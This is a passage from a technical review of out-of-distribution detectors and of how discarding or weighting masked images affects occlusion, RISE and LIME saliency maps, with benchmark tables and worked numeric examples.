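| A | 1, 3 | 5, 3, 1 | 0.87 | 5.14 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0 | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87 | 2.14 | 16 |

Feature $b$ raises all three logits equally, so it cancels in the softmax, but the energy and the distance both show that copy B is unusual. A third feature with no weight for any class would affect only the distance. None of these numbers shows why $b$ is low in copy B. The fill may have disturbed it, or $b$ may respond to visible fur and the mask may have hidden most of the dog.

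### ODIN and Generalized ODIN

ODIN keeps the highest probability as its score but changes how the network computes it. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, describe its two steps. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, and it shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the highest probability:

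$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\right), \qquad s(x) = \max_k p_k(\tilde{x};T)$$

The pixel shift tends to raise the probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The effect of the temperature is easiest to see when $T$ is large. With $K$ classes and an average logit $\bar z$, the highest probability is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{\max_k z_k - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

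The score therefore ranks images by the gap between the largest logit and the mean logit. That gap is 2 for both copies in the example, so only the pixel shift, not the temperature, might separate them.

ODIN needs a gradient and an extra run of the network for each image. It also needs values for $T$ and $\varepsilon$, which its inventors chose using samples of the same OOD data they wanted to detect. The original Mahalanobis method has similar settings. Someone who masks photographs has no labelled collection of bad masked images on which to tune these settings.

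Generalized ODIN removes the need for OOD samples but requires a new output layer. In the version that Qiu and colleagues use for their inlier score, the logits are

$$z_c(x) = \frac{u_c(x)}{g(x)}, \qquad u_c(x) = \frac{w_c^\top h(x)}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

The numerator $u_c$ is the cosine of the angle between the image's features and the weight vector of class $c$. The denominator $g$ is a temperature that the network learns to set for each image. Training uses the whole fraction, while the detector uses only the largest $u_c$. This is meant to separate how closely an image matches a class from how sharp the probabilities are. Because every training image is in-distribution, the labels provide no direct supervision for separating $u_c$ from $g$, so the separation depends on the design of the layer.

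The main drawback of Generalized ODIN for explanations is that it requires retraining. If the classifier under study already exists, the method measures how far out of distribution a masked image is for a different network.

### New classes and altered images

Most benchmarks for these detectors use images of classes that the classifier never learned, which the literature calls semantic shift. Masking a photograph of a dog changes the image but not its class, which is an example of covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts altered images of known classes, such as a blurry photograph of a dog, as in-distribution because their class is unchanged. A mask filter, however, should reject such an image if the alteration has distorted the prediction.

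OpenOOD v1.5 compares about 40 methods on new classes. It divides them into a near group, which detectors find hard, and a far group, such as close-up textures, which they find easier. These are the AUROC values in per cent, near first and then far:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0 / 90.7 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
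| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Deep-kNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| Generalized ODIN | 89.1 / 95.5 | 70.8 / 85.5 |

On ImageNet's near group, none of the alternatives beats confidence. Zhang and colleagues found no method that won on every benchmark.

Gursoy and Mansard ran a newer comparison on four ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers. They tested new classes and also images that adversarial attacks had altered to cause a misclassification. In the second test, an altered image of a known class counts as OOD, which is closer to what a mask filter needs. The first number is the AUROC for new classes and the second is for attacked images:

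| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 80.6 / 59.6 | 87.1 / 61.4 | 79.8 / 58.4 | 81.5 / 60.0 |
| Energy | 82.7 / 54.6 | 92.1 / 70.3 | 70.7 / 59.6 | 77.3 / 59.4 |
| Deep-kNN | 80.6 / 58.0 | 90.3 / 58.9 | 82.5 / 55.0 | 80.5 / 59.2 |
| ODIN | 82.1 / 47.8 | 89.4 / 63.9 | 70.2 / 55.9 | 70.7 / 54.0 |

Energy detects new classes better than confidence does on the convolutional networks, but it does worse than confidence on both transformers. On attacked images, most of the scores are not far above chance. These numbers probably understate how well the detectors would work on masked images, because adversarial changes are nearly invisible, unlike a grey square. Still, a good result on new classes doesn't guarantee a good one on altered images. Auditors have a further reason to detect perturbed inputs, because people can build a classifier to behave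 differently on them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which adds shifted images of known classes to the in-distribution side, including images with noise or blur, drawings and other renditions, and a newly collected test set. The detector should accept all of them and still reject new classes. For most detectors, the AUROC on ImageNet's near group fell by more than 10 points. The AUROC for confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near group and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far group. In a harder variant, where every known-class image was shifted, *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports 59.4% for energy and 58.0% for ODIN.

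This drop is a failure by OpenOOD's standard, but it is partly encouraging for a mask filter because it means the scores respond to altered images. However, they may be responding to how hard the images are to classify. The full-spectrum test has 45,000 ordinary photographs and about 50,000 altered ones, so an overall AUROC of 60.8% implies roughly 47% for the altered ones alone. This means the network was less confident about an altered photograph of a known class than about a photograph of an unknown class slightly more than half the time. The same calculation with the reported accuracies implies that the network classified only about 35% of the altered photographs correctly, so its low confidence was often reasonable.

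### Rulers, ink and small squares

Published comparisons of these detectors on masked images from occlusion, RISE or LIME are hard to find. The closest substitutes use medical images in which something foreign covers a small area.

Anthony and Kamnitsas trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on ultrasound images without written annotations. They then tested detectors on 478 images that did contain these artefacts. For ODIN, they report the best result after tuning on the OOD images, so its numbers are an upper bound. The AUROC values are:

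| Detector | Rulers, ResNet18 | Rulers, VGG16 | Annotations, ResNet18 | Annotations, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 49.3 | 51.9 | 55.8 | 52.4 |
| Energy | 48.5 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 51.9 |
| ODIN | 64.6 | 52.0 | 58.7 | 53.6 |
| Mahalanobis, early layer | 76.9 | 72.5 | 77.1 | 72.5 |

Confidence and energy were nearly useless here. The Mahalanobis score was clearly the best of the four, although it had the lowest AUROC of them in OpenOOD's ImageNet test. The choice of layer probably explains much of this difference. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, which are the features that make a ruler stand out.

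The researchers also made a copy of each image and painted over the artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. Comparing the two versions showed that an artefact can raise the network's confidence. Discarding low-confidence images improved accuracy but made the predictions less trustworthy, since a larger share of the remaining predictions on images with artefacts were correct only because of the artefact.

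In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors and found that most detect an artefact more easily when its colour resembles that of the object the classifier is trained to recognise. With a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The researchers also added squares covering 1% of the image to chest X-rays. Bright squares were easier to detect when the classifier was trained on normal X-rays, in which the heart is bright, and dark squares were easier to detect when it was trained on X-rays with artificially darkened hearts.

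On the skin images, the average gap between similar and dissimilar colours was 7.1 points for detectors based on hidden features and 1.5 points for those based on the output. The proposed explanation is that colour already varies a lot among the training images, so $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the Mahalanobis score gives little weight to a change of colour, however strange it looks. If this carries over to masks, the fill colour affects both the artefact and the chance that a feature-based filter will detect it.

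Anthony, Liang and colleagues left out larger colour charts, those covering 10% or more of the image, because detectors caught them easily whatever their colour. A RISE mask hides about half the image, so a good detector might flag nearly every masked copy. That would give an excellent AUROC for distinguishing masked from intact photographs, but it wouldn't help a filter, which has to rank the masked copies against one another.

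Benchmark designers usually treat mask-like artefacts as a nuisance. Techapanurak and colleagues found that images in two popular OOD sets had a black frame two pixels wide. They expected the frame to make detection easier, so they based their main results on versions without it. Zhang and colleagues excluded two other sets because obvious artefacts made detection trivial.

### How the scores respond to lost evidence

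For a filter, a detector that notices the fill is only useful if it doesn't react just as strongly to the loss of the object. The energy score certainly reacts to lost evidence. Differentiating it with $T = 1$ gives

$$\frac{\partial(-E)}{\partial z_c} = p_c(x)$$

When "dog" has a probability of 0.87, a small fall in its logit lowers the negative energy by 87% of that amount. A rise in any logit, including one caused by the fill, increases the negative energy. In the earlier three-class example, the intact dog photograph has logits of 5, 3 and 1, which give a negative energy of 5.14. The copy that only lost its evidence for "dog" scores 3.41, and the copy that the fill made look like a crossword scores 6.35. An energy filter would therefore rate the crossword-like copy as more familiar than the original photograph.

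Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) give a less artificial example in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*. They analysed how an energy detector judges images that a classifier labels "dolphin". Two of the most important visual concepts were dolphin-like skin and the wavy surface of the sea. A mask over the dolphin would remove the skin, so it would probably lower the detector's score even if the fill were perfectly natural.

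ODIN starts from the same probabilities as confidence, so removing evidence should affect both scores in much the same way. Generalized ODIN's cosine falls when the object's features are hidden, unless something else in the image matches another class. With either method, a tennis ball left in view could keep the score high after the dog is covered.

How well the distance-based scores detect masked images probably depends on the layer. Late layers encode what the object is, so hiding the dog should move the features away from the training dogs. But a pattern of black squares may also move them towards the training crosswords, and both distances are small when the features are close to those of any class. Early layers should respond more to edges and colours than to what the object is. Anthony and Kamnitsas's results fit this, because their early-layer Mahalanobis score found the artefacts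 but was poor at separating correct from incorrect diagnoses. On the ultrasound images with ResNet18, its AUROC for separating diagnoses was 52.7%, compared with 66.3% for confidence. An early layer therefore seems more promising for a mask filter, though a ruler hides far less evidence than a typical mask does.

The detector that Kim and colleagues trained on inpainted photographs learned to use missing evidence as its criterion for OOD. This suits a system that should reject images without a recognisable object, but in an attribution method the detector would tend to reject the masked images that show which regions matter most.

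## What discarding masked images does to the explanation

A filter based on the classifier's confidence also tends to reject masks that hide the object, and this follows from the definition of confidence.

### Selecting on the outcome

The maximum that defines confidence includes the class under explanation. For every masked image $x_i$, therefore,

$$\max_k p_k(x_i) \geq f(x_i)$$

where $f$ is again the target-class probability. If a filter discards $x_i$ because its confidence is below the threshold $\tau$, then $f(x_i)$ must be below $\tau$ as well. In sliding-patch occlusion, the score of a patch is $\phi_P = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus P})$, so every discarded patch had a score of

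$$\phi_P > f(x) - \tau$$

If the original probability is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.5, the filter can only remove patches that scored above 0.40, so it never removes a patch whose masking barely changed the probability.

Some patches with scores above 0.40 do survive the filter. When they are masked, the target-class probability is below 0.5, but the classifier is at least 50% confident in some other class. That prediction can be reasonable, as when hiding the dog's face leaves only the tennis ball, but a strong artefact can also produce it.

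Discarding masked images based on the classifier's confidence is selection on the outcome. A trial of a blood-pressure drug would have the same flaw if the researchers dropped the patients whose pressure fell the most. Sampling more masked images doesn't remove the bias, because the filter discards the same kind of image every time.

Here is an invented example for a photograph that the classifier labels "dog" with a probability of 0.90:

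| Hidden region | Probability of "dog" | Occlusion score | Confidence | Filter at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Discards |
| Body | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 (dog) | Keeps |
| Grass | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.86 (dog) | Keeps |
| Corner | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 (crossword) | Keeps |

Before filtering, the corner ranks first because of an artefact, and the head ranks second. Filtering leaves the corner in first place but removes the head's score. If the software replaces the missing score with zero, the head will look irrelevant on the map.

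The filter does remove weaker artefacts. Suppose the patch in the corner gave "dog" 0.40 and "crossword" 0.35 instead. The confidence would be 0.40, and the filter would correctly delete a false score of 0.50. But it would still delete the head's score, and we couldn't distinguish the two cases by their confidence values.

Overlapping patches reduce this effect but don't remove it. If a 64×64 window moves 8 pixels at a time, a pixel far from the border lies under 64 different windows. In the version of occlusion that Qiu and colleagues describe, the pixel's score is the sum of the drops from all of them. For a pixel in the dog's eye, the filter removes windows that cover the whole head and keeps those that cover only part of it. The eye still gets a score, but the sum no longer includes the largest drops.

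### Two ways to average in RISE

For RISE, take an image with just two regions, the object and its background, each visible half the time. The four possible masked images are then equally common:

| Visible | Target-class probability | Confidence | Filter at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | Keeps |
| Object only | 0.8 | 0.8 | Keeps |
| Background only | 0.2 | 0.4 | Discards |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 | Discards |

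A region's score is the average probability over the images that show it. Without a filter, that gives 0.85 for the object and 0.55 for the background. With a filter, the result depends on a detail of the normalisation:

| Calculation | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Filter, average over the kept images that show the region | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Filter, RISE's original normalisation | 0.85 | 0.45 |

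Petsiuk and colleagues define importance as a conditional expectation, which suggests averaging over the kept images. Doing so ranks the background above the object. The object is visible in every kept image, so its score is the average of all of them. The background scores higher because its average leaves out the kept image where it was hidden, which had a slightly lower probability. In general, if a region matters so much to the classifier that every image without it fails the filter, its score is the average of all the kept images, and any other region that helps even a little scores higher.

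RISE instead divides the sum by the number of masks times their expected visibility, both of which are fixed when the masks are drawn. Here the divisor is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a user drops the discarded images from the sum but keeps this divisor, the object scores 1.7/2 = 0.85 and the background 0.9/2 = 0.45. Counting only the two kept masks in the divisor doubles both scores without changing their ranking.

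Dropping a term from a sum has the same effect as setting its probability to zero, so the filter has replaced a measured 0.2 with 0. This widens the gap between object and background from 0.30 to 0.40, but the apparent improvement comes with an error. The error is small if the image does not contain the object, and large if the object is visible and the fill has lowered the confidence.

For example, suppose the fill spoils the object-only image, so that the classifier gives the target class 0.40, with a confidence of 0.45. Without a filter, the object still scores higher than the other region, 0.65 to 0.55. The filter correctly removes the spoiled image, but this leaves only the intact photograph, so the two regions tie at 0.90 or 0.45, depending on the normalisation.

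### A LIME weight that cannot be estimated

LIME fits a linear model to the same four images. With a constant term, the fit is exact:

$$g(z') = 0.10 + 0.70\,z'_{\text{object}} + 0.10\,z'_{\text{background}}$$

Both images left after filtering show the object, so $z'_{\text{object}}$ is always 1. The background's weight is still 0.10, but the data now determine only the sum of the constant and the object's weight, which is 0.80. A constant of 0.10 with an object weight of 0.70 fits perfectly, and so does a constant of 0.80 with an object weight of 0. A fitting procedure that penalises large weights but not the constant will give the object a weight of 0.

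Leaving out the constant gives the object a weight of 0.80, but this assumes that the classifier assigns a probability of 0 to an image with everything hidden. It actually assigns that image 0.10, but the filter has discarded it.

The usual check on a LIME map, which measures how well the linear model matches the network, won't reveal the problem. In the example, the linear model matches the network perfectly on both remaining images, whatever weight the object gets. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this check to help interpret LIME maps for networks that judge whether images look authentic.

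### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and there are several more careful ways to set one. The table applies them to the four patches on the dog photograph:

| Rule | What it is meant to fix | Discarded patches |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: confidence of at least 0.5 | | Head |
| Relative: at least 70% of the original image's confidence | Photographs that start with low confidence | Head, body |
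| Quantile: drop the lower half | An unpredictable number of kept images | Head, body |
| Matched on area: drop the lower half among masks that hide equal areas | Large masks failing more often than small ones | Head, body |

An absolute threshold is harder to meet for images that start with low confidence. If the intact image has a confidence of only 0.55, almost any mask will push it below a threshold of 0.5. A relative threshold avoids this, but it selects patches even more explicitly by how much masking them lowers the confidence. When the class being explained is the top class and the masked image must keep a share $r$ of the original confidence, every discarded patch satisfies $\phi_P > (1-r)f(x)$. With $r = 0.7$, the filter removes only patches whose masking lowers the class probability by more than 30% of its original value.

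A quantile threshold guarantees the sample size, but it discards half of the images regardless of how many are bad.

Matching on area doesn't help with sliding-patch occlusion or the RISE example, although it seems the most principled option because the link between confidence and accuracy changes with the fraction hidden. Once the area is the same, much of the difference in confidence comes from what the mask covered. In sliding-patch occlusion, every patch already has the same area, so matching changes nothing. In the RISE example, if the two regions are equally large, the images that hide exactly one of them have confidences of 0.8 and 0.4, and the rule keeps the one that shows the object.

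One could also require the top class to stay the same, which would catch the crossword in the corner. But with a threshold of 0.5 as well, no patch in the map can score above 0.40, and any region whose masking changes the label is left out of the map.

A small change in the threshold can change which region scores higher. In the RISE example, a threshold of 0.39 keeps the background-only image, so the averages are the same as without a filter. A threshold of 0.41 discards that image, and the background's average rises above the object's. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), which trains a network to output a separate confidence estimate, also warns that out-of-distribution detectors in general can be sensitive to the threshold.

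A threshold can also come from ordinary images, for instance the value that 95% of them exceed, so that its meaning doesn't depend on the masks. But it may reject most heavily masked images, and if the score is confidence, those that pass are still selected by their outcome.

### Losing samples

Even a filter that discarded masked images at random would make the map noisier. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* uses 1,200 masked copies per image, divides each image into at most 150 superpixels and keeps each superpixel visible with a probability of 0.7. Each superpixel is therefore hidden in about 360 copies. If $n$ is the number of copies and $q$ the share in which a superpixel is visible, the standard error of its weight is roughly proportional to

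$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,q\,(1-q)}}$$

Discarding three quarters of the copies at random leaves 300 and doubles the standard error. A confidence filter increases the error more for the superpixels that matter most. Suppose it also leaves 300 copies, but only 15 of them (5%) hide a decisive superpixel. The standard error of that superpixel's weight is then about 4.2 times the original. The real figure would be higher, since 300 copies are few for fitting 150 weights.

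LIME's explanations are already imprecise. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method, lists instability between repeated runs among its known problems, along with the time it takes to classify all the masked copies.

Drawing new masks until enough have passed restores the number of images, but not the kind that the filter rejects. In the two-region example, a user could draw masks indefinitely and never keep one that hides the object. Redrawing also takes more computation. If one mask in ten passes, a RISE map based on 8,000 kept masks needs about 80,000 runs of the classifier.

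### Published filters

Qiu and colleagues argue against a hard confidence threshold but don't test one. Published experiments that apply one to the masked images used by occlusion, RISE or LIME are hard to find. The closest work uses tabular data instead of photographs, or applies the threshold to something other than masked images.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) presents a complete discard-and-redraw procedure for LIME and for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The procedure is meant to protect auditors from being deceived by a company whose model recognises an explanation method's artificial inputs and behaves well only on those. For example, the model might use race to make decisions about real people but use a harmless feature on perturbed records.

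Their detector looks up the nearest ordinary records to each perturbed one and checks whether the model gave them the same label. If $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours with the same label and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to neighbours with a different label, the score is

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

A low score means the label doesn't fit the surroundings. Carmichael and Scheirer set the threshold at a chosen percentile of ordinary records' scores, discard perturbed records that fall below it, and draw replacements until they have the required number.

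They measured how well the explanation's ranking of features matched the features the model actually used. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants will reoffend, LIME scored 0.31 on an honest model and 0.10 on a cheating one that used two harmless features. The filter raised the score on the cheating model to 0.31. Without an attack, the filter's effect was less consistent. On a dataset of crime rates in US communities, it lowered LIME's score from 0.21 to 0.16 and raised SHAP's from 0.08 to 0.20.

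This score uses the model's output, so filtering by it could also select on the outcome. If changing one decisive feature flips the label, the new label may disagree with the neighbours' labels, and the filter may discard the record that shows the feature's importance. This seems to have done little damage in these tests, since the size of the feature scores hardly changed when there was no attack. But the models were simple rules based on one or two features, and a network that classifies photographs is a much harder case.

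*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a hard filter that ignores the model's output. Its method, ManifoldShap, fixes some features at their real values, draws the others, and averages the predictions only over inputs inside a region $\mathcal{Z}$:

$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\,\mathbb{1}(X \in \mathcal{Z}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right]}{P\left(X \in \mathcal{Z} \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right)}$$

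The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $do$ means that the experimenter sets the features in $S$ without regard to the others. Dividing by the share of accepted inputs corresponds to averaging over the kept images in RISE. The region can be the set of all inputs whose probability density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that holds a given share of the data.

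With this filter, if two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere inside $\mathcal{Z}$, their values $v(S)$ also differ by at most $\delta$, regardless of how the models behave outside $\mathcal{Z}$. People discard OOD images to get this protection, but no filter based on confidence can provide it, because changing the model changes which inputs pass.

But the filter can make the explanation less accurate. In one test, the model's output was equal to the first of two features and didn't depend on the second, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the first. Unfiltered Shapley values ranked the first feature higher for all 500 data points, while ManifoldShap ranked the irrelevant one higher for 4% of them. When the researchers changed the model so that its outputs were wrong outside the region, the unfiltered method was wrong for more than half of the points and ManifoldShap for about 10%.

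The 4% comes from the filter itself. Because the features are correlated, fixing the second one at a high value means that the filter passes mostly high values of the first. The average output rises, and the explanation attributes some of it to the irrelevant feature. A stricter threshold gives more protection but makes this error larger. In further tests on COMPAS and the communities data, the altered model's decoy features never ranked first when the filter was used. Those tests used the same learned boundary to alter the model and to filter its inputs, which favours the filter.

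The third result comes from object detection, where a model returns many boxes for each image, each with its own confidence. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, look for the regions a detector needs in order to find a given object. They show the detector a few regions at a time and score each set by its best box:

$$\max_i\; \text{IoU}(b_{\text{target}}, b_i)\cdot s_i$$

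IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and $s_i$ is the detector's confidence in box $i$ for the class in question. A second score measures how badly the detector does when the same regions are missing. A greedy search then adds the region that raises the total most.

Many detectors discard low-confidence boxes. Chen and colleagues tested what that does to their explanations of Grounding DINO:

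| Minimum box confidence | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5459 | 0.0375 |
| 0.1 | 0.5267 | 0.0396 |
| 0.2 | 0.5165 | 0.0423 |
| 0.35 | 0.4862 | 0.0641 |

All of their other faithfulness scores got worse as well, and they advise against thresholds. This is a reason for caution, but the experiment didn't test discarding masked images, because the threshold removes boxes from the output for a masked image and keeps the image in the search. If no box passes, the best available score is presumably zero, which resembles RISE with its original normalisation. The scores probably got worse because the search uses even weak responses to choose which region to add next, and a threshold makes all weak responses look the same. Insertion and Deletion also set hidden pixels to zero here, so the experiment can't show whether a threshold removes artefacts.

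*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) also searches for a small set of important regions and notes that such searches do worse on OOD inputs. It adds a measure of uncertainty to the search objective and doesn't discard candidates.

### When a filter could be safe

A filter does not favour any region if, among masks of the same size and shape, a mask's chance of passing is unrelated to the evidence it hides. Such a filter may still change the proportion of large masks, but masks over the head pass as often as similar masks over the grass.

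Rules that depend only on the mask meet this condition. Sakowicz adds such a rule to RISE, excluding masks that hide everything or nothing because they carry no information about location. On a 4×4 grid where each cell is visible with a probability of 1/16, a mask hides the whole image 36% of the time. With RISE's usual 7×7 grid and a probability of one half, this almost never happens.

It is easy to check that this rule is harmless. A completely hidden image never enters a RISE average, because no pixel is visible in it. A completely visible image enters every pixel's average with the same share $a$, so the original score $S$ and the filtered score $S'$ are related by

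$$S(\lambda) = a\,f(x) + (1-a)\,S'(\lambda)$$

The ranking of the pixels stays the same if we ignore the soft edges of real RISE masks. LIME's usual proximity weight also depends only on the mask. In the form Knab and colleagues give, the squared distance from the original is the number of hidden superpixels.

Limiting how much of the image can be hidden is nearly as safe. In the two-region example, discarding only the image with everything hidden leaves the RISE scores at 0.85 and 0.55 and the LIME weights at 0.70 and 0.10. But with a stricter limit, the explanation covers only the effects of hiding smaller areas. If either ear is enough to identify the dog, masks too small to hide both won't show that the ears matter.

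These rules don't take the image's content into account. A user could apply them before running the classifier, so they amount to choosing better masks, and they can't detect that one particular patch has made a corner look like a crossword. A filter that can detect this has to use the pixels, and then the condition may fail in ways unrelated to the classifier's output. If a white dog is on a dark lawn and the fill is black, patches on the dog have sharp edges and patches on the lawn have faint ones. A detector that responds only to edges would then discard the images with patches on the dog. The early-layer Mahalanobis score looked promising, but it could easily do the same.

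Filtering the fills instead of the masks would avoid much of this. For each mask, an experimenter could make several copies with different fills and keep the one that the detector scores as most in-distribution. Every mask would stay in the sample, so no region could drop out of the map. The detector should not use classifier confidence as its score. If the classifier has low confidence in every class when a black patch covers the dog's head, but gives "crossword" 70% when the patch is grey, choosing by confidence would keep the grey copy.

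## Weighting masked images instead of discarding them

Qiu and colleagues keep every masked image and multiply its prediction by an inlier score, because a threshold is hard to tune and gives equal weight to every image that passes. With every image kept, a region can't disappear from the map when all the masks that hide it would have failed the threshold, and LIME still has the masked copies it needs to estimate each region's weight.

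### The inlier score

The method starts from a rule of probability. Write "in" for the statement that image $x$ is in-distribution. Then, for a class $c$,

$$p(c, \text{in} \mid x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\; p(c \mid \text{in}, x)$$

Qiu and colleagues treat the classifier's ordinary output as $p(c \mid \text{in}, x)$ because the classifier was trained only on in-distribution images. They use the inlier score in place of $p(\text{in} \mid x)$.

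To compute the score, they use the cosine similarities from Generalized ODIN, in which each class has a weight vector that acts as its centre. Let $u(x)$ be the similarity between an image's features and the nearest class centre. The inlier score of a masked copy $x_i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{u(x_i) - u(x_{\text{grey}})}{u(x) - u(x_{\text{grey}})}$$

where $x_{\text{grey}}$ is a completely grey image. If the grey image has a similarity of 0.2, the original 0.8 and the masked copy 0.5, the score is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

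This scaling puts the grey image at 0 and the original at 1 for every photograph, even one that lies far from all the class centres, so scores from different photographs aren't comparable. A score of 0.5 also doesn't mean a 50% chance that the image is in-distribution, since that chance depends on what fraction of the inputs are in-distribution.

The scores come from a separately trained ResNet-50 and not from the classifier under explanation.

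The product also measures something different from the classifier's output alone. If a mask leaves a dog fully visible and turns everything else black, the probability that the image shows a dog should be high, but the probability that it is an ordinary photograph showing a dog should be close to zero. A map built from the product therefore partly shows which regions make the image look like an ordinary photograph.

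### The score in RISE, occlusion, LIME and Deletion

In all four procedures, the product $s_i f(x_i)$ replaces the target-class probability $f(x_i)$ of a masked image:

| Procedure | Formula |
|---|---|
| RISE+ | $S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_i s_i\, f(x_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$ |
| OCCLUSION+ | $\phi_P = f(x) - s_P\, f(x_{\setminus P})$, summed over the patches that cover a pixel |
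| LIME+ | minimise $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(s_z f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$ |
| Deletion+ | area under the curve of $s_k f(x_k)$, where $x_k$ is the image after step $k$ |

"Weighting" is a slightly misleading name for this. LIME's proximity factor $\pi_x$ is a true weight, so a masked copy with $\pi_x = 0$ drops out of the fit. In LIME+, a copy with an inlier score of 0 keeps its full weight $\pi_x$, but the linear model is fitted to a class probability of 0 for it. RISE+ also keeps such a copy and counts its class probability as 0, as does a filter that uses RISE's original normalisation.

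A true weighted average for RISE would also divide by the weights:

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, f(x_i)\, M_i(\lambda)}{\sum_i s_i\, M_i(\lambda)}$$

To see the difference, return to the image with two regions, object and background, and give its four masked copies these invented inlier scores:

| Visible | Target-class probability | Inlier score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
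| Object only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Background only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The methods then score the two regions as follows, with equal proximity weights for LIME:

| Method | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| RISE+ | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| RISE with a true weighted average | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| LIME+ | 0.74 | 0.16 |

All of them rank the object first, but the true weighted average comes closest to a tie because it discounts the background-only image, which is the best evidence that the object matters. If the inlier score of that image fell below about 0.07, the background would rank above the object, as it did with a confidence filter. RISE+ avoids this reversal because it counts an unfamiliar image as a low probability instead of ignoring it.

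### Mixed results

Qiu and colleagues explained ResNet-50 and VGG16 on ImageNet and on VOC, a smaller collection of everyday scenes, and evaluated the maps on groups of 500 images. On ImageNet, RISE+ was slightly better than RISE. On VOC, OCCLUSION+ located objects less accurately than ordinary occlusion. With ResNet-50 on VOC, the two deletion tests disagreed about RISE+ (lower is better for both):

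| Map | Deletion | Deletion+ |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.187 | 0.120 |
| RISE+ | 0.212 | 0.083 |

These numbers come from the 2021 version of the paper. The abstract of the 2022 conference version, *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data*, describes the new methods as superior "in most cases", which is consistent with mixed results.

In the table, Deletion is the average of $f$ over the steps of the test, and Deletion+ is the average of $s f$. Dividing Deletion+ by Deletion gives the mean inlier score along the curve, with each step weighted by its class probability. This is 0.120/0.187 = 0.64 for RISE and 0.083/0.212 = 0.39 for RISE+. Hiding pixels in the order set by RISE+ therefore made the images look unfamiliar much sooner, while the class probability fell more slowly. The improvement on Deletion+ comes entirely from the lower inlier score,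 because with a mean inlier score of 0.64, RISE+ would have got 0.136, which is worse than RISE.

Deletion+ is supposed to correct for overconfidence, where a classifier still gives a class a high probability after most of the image is hidden. But a low inlier score always lowers the curve, and a lower curve counts as better. Suppose one map makes the test hide scattered squares, so that the image soon looks like a crossword, and another makes it hide one compact block. If the class probability falls equally fast in both cases, Deletion+ favours the first map because its stranger images get lower inlier scores.

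Deletion+ uses the same inlier score as RISE+, so if the score is wrong about certain images, the map and the test share the error. This can matter a lot, since in Picard and colleagues' linear model the fill used by the test determined which attribution method scored best.

### Nearly identical maps for different photographs

RISE+ improved most on what Qiu and colleagues call the degradation problem, in which RISE returns nearly the same map regardless of what the photograph shows. This happened for 7.4% of images.

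The RISE formula explains how this can happen. If the classifier gives the target class the same probability $a$ for every masked image, then

$$S(\lambda) \approx a \cdot \frac{\sum_i M_i(\lambda)}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}$$

and the photograph no longer affects the pattern. All that remains is how often the random masks happened to leave each pixel visible. With 4,000 masks and a visibility of one half, this count has a standard deviation of about 1.6% of its mean, ignoring the masks' soft edges. That is a tiny variation, but plotting software often stretches the scores to fill the whole colour range. Every photograph processed with the same masks then shows the same bright and dark patches.

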